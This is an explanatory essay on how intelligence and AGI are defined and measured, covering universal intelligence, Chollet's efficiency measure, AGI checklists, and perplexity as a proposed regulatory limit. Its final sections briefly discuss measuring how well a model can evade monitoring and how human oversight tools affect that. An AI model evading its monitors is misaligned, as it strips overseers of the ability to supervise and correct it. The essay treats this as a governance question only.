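Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest anyone has encountered. The terms openly use people as the reference point, but they describe resemblance without treating it as a merit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that "ours" needs defining too, since a hunter-gatherer and an American student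 may find each other's intelligence less familiar than their neighbours'.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that anyone waiting for a recognisably humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard. Such a machine would give warning if intelligence lay on a single scale, because a machine would then have to pass through the human level before exceeding it. But a strange intelligence could far exceed people at most things that matter and still fail at something a child can do. The mixed results of 2026, when AI systems proved famous conjectures but failed most freelance projects, fit this view.

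Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see a consequence for moral standing, meaning whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, a highly intelligent AI could have moral standing without resembling us. But intelligence may matter only because, in people, it goes together with something else, such as the capacity to feel. A strange intelligence might have one without the other, so we can't assume that the two go together in a machine just because we have seen them together in humans and other animals.

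### Generality and capability

Some systems are nevertheless broader than others, however we weight different tasks. Deep Blue played only chess. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. The newer system is broader than Deep Blue because it plays chess and other games as well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

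This gives only a partial ranking by breadth. It places people above Deep Blue, but it doesn't show whether a person or a language model is broader, because each can do things the other can't. The supplement acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory of generality or a formal way to count the challenges a mind might face.

One way to make progress is to measure how general a system is separately from how capable it is. Start with a scale of task difficulty, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Its spread, *S*, measures how far its successes are scattered across the scale:

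Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread, so a smaller spread means a more general system. The spread is zero for a system that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. On a scale from 0 to 10, three imaginary systems compare as follows.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
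| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| C | Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 |

A and B are equally capable, but B may be a specialist that solves every problem in half the subjects and none in the rest. C is as general as A but much less capable, like an assistant that can do any simple errand. Separating capability from generality clears up the argument about Carlsen. Losing to a computer shows a limit to human capability at chess, but it has no bearing on how evenly human abilities are spread.

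How general human intelligence looks depends on how we rank tasks by difficulty. If we rank them by how hard people find them, people will look very general, because the easy tasks are by definition those most people can do. A language model that proves theorems but fails at a simple errand will look uneven. If we instead rank tasks by how much computation they take, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is easier than seeing a cup, and people will look uneven because they fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

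People can still come out as generalists when problems are ranked by a measure that doesn't depend on what people find hard. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters, which the researchers ranked by the computation needed to produce them. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable, solving some difficult series of that kind, but they failed simple ones with a different pattern. Most of the people were therefore more general than those programs, although letter puzzles are a very small part of what minds do.

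### Whether language models already qualify

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence. They set aside LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist, calling it coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. Their conclusion is conditional. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Erika Johnson, reporting for the University of California.

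The word "individual" matters because no single person has mastered every subject. People with general intelligence also make mistakes and have false memories. Chen and colleagues therefore don't require perfection or mastery of everything, and they don't require a humanlike design either. They look for competence across many domains and sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work such as solving doctoral problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. Since then, AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which belongs near the third level, at least in mathematics.

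Hassabis requires a machine to match everything the human brain has been shown to do, including Einstein's work, while Chen and colleagues ask it to match one person. This difference explains much of their disagreement. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Hassabis's view that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and two weeks later the *Nature* article announced that AGI had arrived.

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In reply to critics who object that language models have no bodies, they argue that requiring a body is an anthropocentric bias, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it had no body and only spoke to them by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their own definition was already anthropocentric. The alien might be intelligent and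 still not meet the definition if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task.

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, denies that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. A table that listed a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation would not be intelligent. When another person talks sensibly, we also know that a human brain produced the words, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to give that knowledge weight.

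His table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is weaker as an argument about actual models. With 30 symbols there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, so no model can store a reply to each. A model that answers new questions well must use some structure the questions share. Maudlin replies that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good answers can be, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

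Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening AGI's original meaning of flexible and reliable competence in new situations. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. The critics also dismiss AI's mathematical results as mostly a rapid search through known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure. That part of their case is out of date, since the Unique Games Conjecture was one of the best-known problems in its field.

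*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is flawed, because such intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities and the question can be answered both yes and no.

Hassabis's demand for consistency is harder to dismiss. He told Manyika that a model might solve an olympiad problem and then fail at elementary mathematics when someone phrased the question slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do. Some of his examples have dated quickly, but the complaint still matters because an employer who has to check a model's simple sums, as they wouldn't with a mathematician, loses much of the benefit of its harder work.

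However, consistency as a test of general intelligence depends on which tasks count as nearly the same. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes an example from Chollet. People are good at looking at a set of points and finding a short route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Changing that one word makes little difference to a computer, so by that standard people are the ones who fail when a question is rephrased slightly.

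## Measures of intelligence and how far they escape the human case

Anyone who measures intelligence without using people as the standard still has to choose which tasks to include, how much each one counts and what success means. People make these choices, so human assumptions can enter a measure even if nobody compares its scores with human ones. Some researchers have tried to keep these assumptions out, while others have stated them openly.

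### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried hardest to create a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and summarized their common features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Even this measure was therefore based on descriptions of human intelligence, although Legg and Hutter add that intelligence could come from capacities that humans don't have.

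An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It acts on an environment, observes what happens, and receives rewards that depend on how well it is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payment rule are the environment. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and guess differently.

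To turn an agent's results in every environment into a single number, Legg and Hutter add them up with weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence, and μ (mu) is an environment. Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits (0s and 1s) of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.

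Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in its description halves its influence on the score. A 3-bit description gives a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit description gives 1/1,024.

There are infinitely many environments, so a measure can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but then gives 58. Examiners reject 58 because its rule is much more complicated. Favouring simple environments also avoids the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem that every pattern is equally likely.

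The formula doesn't include how hard people find a task. Its weights don't depend on any other kind of difficulty either, since a very complex environment may give the agent full reward whatever it does. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "non-anthropocentric".

They also acknowledge that the measure is difficult to turn into a practical test, because no program can work out K for every environment. A computer can only get closer to an agent's true score by doing more calculation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the measure's preference for simplicity. Being easier to use doesn't by itself make a simple explanation more likely to be true.

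### How the ranking depends on a machine

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. K is defined relative to a particular imaginary computer, called the reference machine, which runs the programs. A program that draws a chessboard can be very short if this machine has a built-in command for drawing one, but otherwise the program has to spell out how to arrange the squares.

Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. A maze expert has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and a card expert has the reverse. On machine 1, the shortest description of the maze is 2 bits long and the shortest description of the card game is 10 bits long. On machine 2, the lengths are swapped.

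| Reference machine | Maze | Card game | Maze expert's score | Card expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2 bits | 10 bits | 0.225 | 0.026 |
| Machine 2 | 10 bits | 2 bits | 0.026 | 0.225 |

On machine 1, the maze expert scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.225, nearly nine times the card expert's score. On machine 2, the card expert leads by the same margin, although both agents are unchanged.

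Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this effect can persist in the full measure, despite the infinitely many other environments it includes. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as desired on some reference machine. For the agent that does nothing, a designer can build such a machine by giving a very short program to a world that provides ordinary rewards until an agent acts and none afterwards. That world then dominates the sum. By a similar method, they showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

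Defenders of the measure can point out that the lengths of descriptions on two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of eight bits changes the weight by a factor of 256, however long the description is.

Their better defence is that a machine designed to favour idleness is contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, and hope someone will find a natural reference machine. But Markus Müller tried to single one out mathematically in 2010 and found that his method had no solution. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from a standard machine doesn't help, because someone has to choose that machine. Researchers would probably choose something close to a familiar programming language, and people design those languages so that the things they often want to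 do are short to write. Human interests would then still affect the ranking, though much less directly than in an exam.

### Skill for the price of experience

An agent can also get a high universal intelligence score by memorising. Leike and Hutter note that an ordinary program could come close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in its early steps, because their version of the measure gives distant rewards very little weight.

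Chollet objects to stored answers, as he did to Deep Blue, because developers can "buy" skill by supplying knowledge or practice. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for how much knowledge the system started with, how much experience it needed, and how far it had to generalise from that experience.

A much simplified version divides the skill a system gains by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. Suppose a novice reaches a skill of 60 at a new card game, starting with 10 units of prior knowledge and using 20 units of experience. A veteran reaches 90, but with 50 units of prior knowledge and 400 of experience. The novice's ratio is 60/30, or 2, and the veteran's is 90/450, or 0.2. By this measure, the novice is ten times as efficient a learner, even though the veteran plays better.

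The units of Chollet's measure are hard to define. His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, as K does, so his measure also depends on a reference machine. There is also no agreed way to count a language model's experience. A model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of similar card games before it plays its first hand.

Chollet's measure relies on the human case much more directly, through its choice of tasks and prior knowledge. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea that the world contains separate objects. A well-read machine should then have no advantage over a person who has never been to school. He calls this human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary", because the human range of tasks is the only one we can assess so far.

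This argument conflates the tasks people care about with the tasks people can do. People care about the shapes of proteins, but nobody can predict the shape of a large protein in their head. Researchers could still assess AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured. A test of intelligence can therefore include tasks far beyond human ability, provided that someone can check the results. Our interests may always influence which tasks we include, but that is no reason to leave out tasks that people can't do, or to assume that every learner should start with a human baby's knowledge.

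Chollet could reply that protein folding is only one task, and that nobody has a broad set of tasks outside the human range for testing general learning. He also claims only that ARC measures a "human-like form" of intelligence, and measuring that does require a human frame of reference. But a low ARC score wouldn't show that a system was slow to learn things that people never do.

### Two lists of human abilities

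*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, explicitly bases its measure on humans. It calls them "the only existing example of general intelligence", which is premise 1 of the single-example argument, and concludes that a test for AGI should follow the human pattern.

Hendrycks and colleagues take that pattern from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to people's test scores. The theory puts the g factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the AGI test with a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that concern the body or the senses, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points out of 100.

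| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total because an engineer can see from them what to work on next. For example, GPT-5 scored 30 points higher overall than GPT-4 but was no better at storing long-term memories.

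Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to emphasise breadth, and the total depends on that choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to intelligence, while a slow system doesn't, yet each failure lowers the total by the same 10 points. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would make the total zero, because GPT-5 scored zero in one domain.

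The list of domains is based on factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't detect an ability that almost everyone has to the same degree. For example, human test scores give psychologists no reason to list the ability to avoid inventing court cases, but some language models have lacked it. This problem is separate from measurement invariance because it concerns abilities that the test leaves out.

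Google DeepMind's framework for tracking progress toward AGI also has ten parts. One of its authors is Shane Legg, who had helped to devise universal intelligence nearly two decades earlier. Burnell and colleagues list the following faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking
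- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

They describe these only as faculties they expect to matter for general intelligence in AI.

Both teams drew on research into the human mind, but their lists differ. Only Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics its own domain, and only the DeepMind team has separate entries for metacognition and social cognition. Researchers who agree to use the human standard must still decide how to divide the human mind into parts.

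The DeepMind team reports a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses instead of a single total, so it doesn't have to choose weights. It also compares the system with a sample of adults, which makes the results easy to understand, because a manager knows roughly what it means for a system to reason better than 90% of adults.

But the scale stops at the best person in the sample. Suppose the best adult solves 50 puzzles out of 1,000, while one AI system solves 60 and another solves 900. Both systems beat everyone in the sample, so they get the same result, although the second solves fifteen times as many puzzles as the first.

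### Predicting text

A scale that stops at the best human is of little use for limiting how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

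The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a probability, and researchers record the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they calculate:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

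Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39. Reversing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 4, the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He notes that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, a program that stores text in fewer bits, because expected words need only short codes. Perplexity is therefore related to K, the length of the shortest description, but is more practical because anyone with the model and the text can calculate it.

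OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.2. But small differences seem to matter a great deal. According to the summary of Pachocki's essay in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

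These scores require no exams or judges, but someone has to choose the text, and most text comes from people. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Even if AI systems wrote some of that code, it uses languages people designed and serves purposes people chose. An intelligence that had never encountered humans would predict the code badly, just as it would fail the Turing test.

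Predicting text takes more than imitating people. If a document contains the product of two ten-digit numbers, a model that can multiply will predict the digits much better than one that has only learned how such documents usually look. Predicting the last line of a proof may require following the proof. A model can also keep improving at predicting text after it has surpassed every person, so this measure extends beyond the human level.

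The choice of text used to calculate perplexity may matter less than one would expect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how the abilities of models that anyone can download changed over time at a given perplexity. The results were much the same whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of training data.

Comparing different companies' models is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of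 text.

Calling perplexity "model IQ" is also misleading because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. An IQ of 130, for example, means doing better than about 98% of them. A log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with people, because the scale has no mark for the human level. To find out, researchers have to give the model and people the same tasks, which means going back to the human standard.

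### Kaplan's criticisms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three drawbacks Kaplan finds in using loss to set limits. First, loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good outputs. Second, developers can shift the number by changing the training mixture or the test format. Third, a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

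Kaplan supports the first point by comparing loss with a capability index. Such indexes, like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combine many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other model in the table, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pre-training scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful.

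Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, the scores of the models he studied still rose on Epoch AI's index about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore slow progress by half at most. He isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, and developers would have a strong reason to put more effort into other methods once a limit was in force.

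Because perplexity is an average, it can also hide important mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) warns against relying on it blindly to choose between models. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and depends on one minus sign. One model gives the minus sign a probability of only 0.01 and every other token 0.9. A second model gives every token 0.85. The first model has the better (lower) log-perplexity, about 0.11 against 0.16, but it would almost certainly get the proof wrong.

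### Science, engineering and rules

The measures suit different purposes, and human choices do more harm to some purposes than to others.

| Measure | Where human choices enter | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Preference for simplicity, reference machine | Proving general results about agents |
| Chollet's measure | Range of tasks, assumed knowledge | Studying how efficiently systems learn |
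| *A Definition of AGI* | List of domains, weights, the educated adult | Finding what a model still lacks |
| Burnell and colleagues' framework | List of faculties, sample of adults | Comparing systems with the public |
| Perplexity | Choice of text | Tracking and forecasting pre-training |

A human standard is riskiest for a scientist who wants to know what all intelligent systems have in common, because using it may mean assuming the answer in advance. Universal intelligence is valuable for this work, even though nobody can use it as a test, because Legg and Hutter defined it exactly enough for others to prove its properties, which no one could do for "human-level". Leike and Hutter, for example, proved that its ranking depends on the choice of reference machine.

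Engineers can tolerate a biased measure if they know what it leaves out. A team that wants a better base model can track the model's loss from week to week without asking whether loss measures intelligence. But Chollet warns that when people optimize a single number, they tend to neglect everything it doesn't measure. The risk grows once the number becomes a legal or commercial limit, because companies then have a reason to lower it without changing what it was supposed to represent.

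Rules often have to refer to people. A bridge's height limit is given in metres, but engineers get the number by measuring the bridge. Lawmakers could similarly use perplexity as a neutral unit and set the limit according to what people can still oversee. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, though the company has not proposed a figure.

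A height limit works for bridges because a lorry's height determines whether it will hit the bridge. Perplexity is less closely related to the danger. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model in Kaplan's table. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

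A model's ability to evade monitoring depends on the monitors as well as the model. If human overseers get better tools, the same model becomes easier to supervise, although its perplexity and universal intelligence don't change. A regulator who left people out of a measure of this ability would no longer be measuring what the rule is about.
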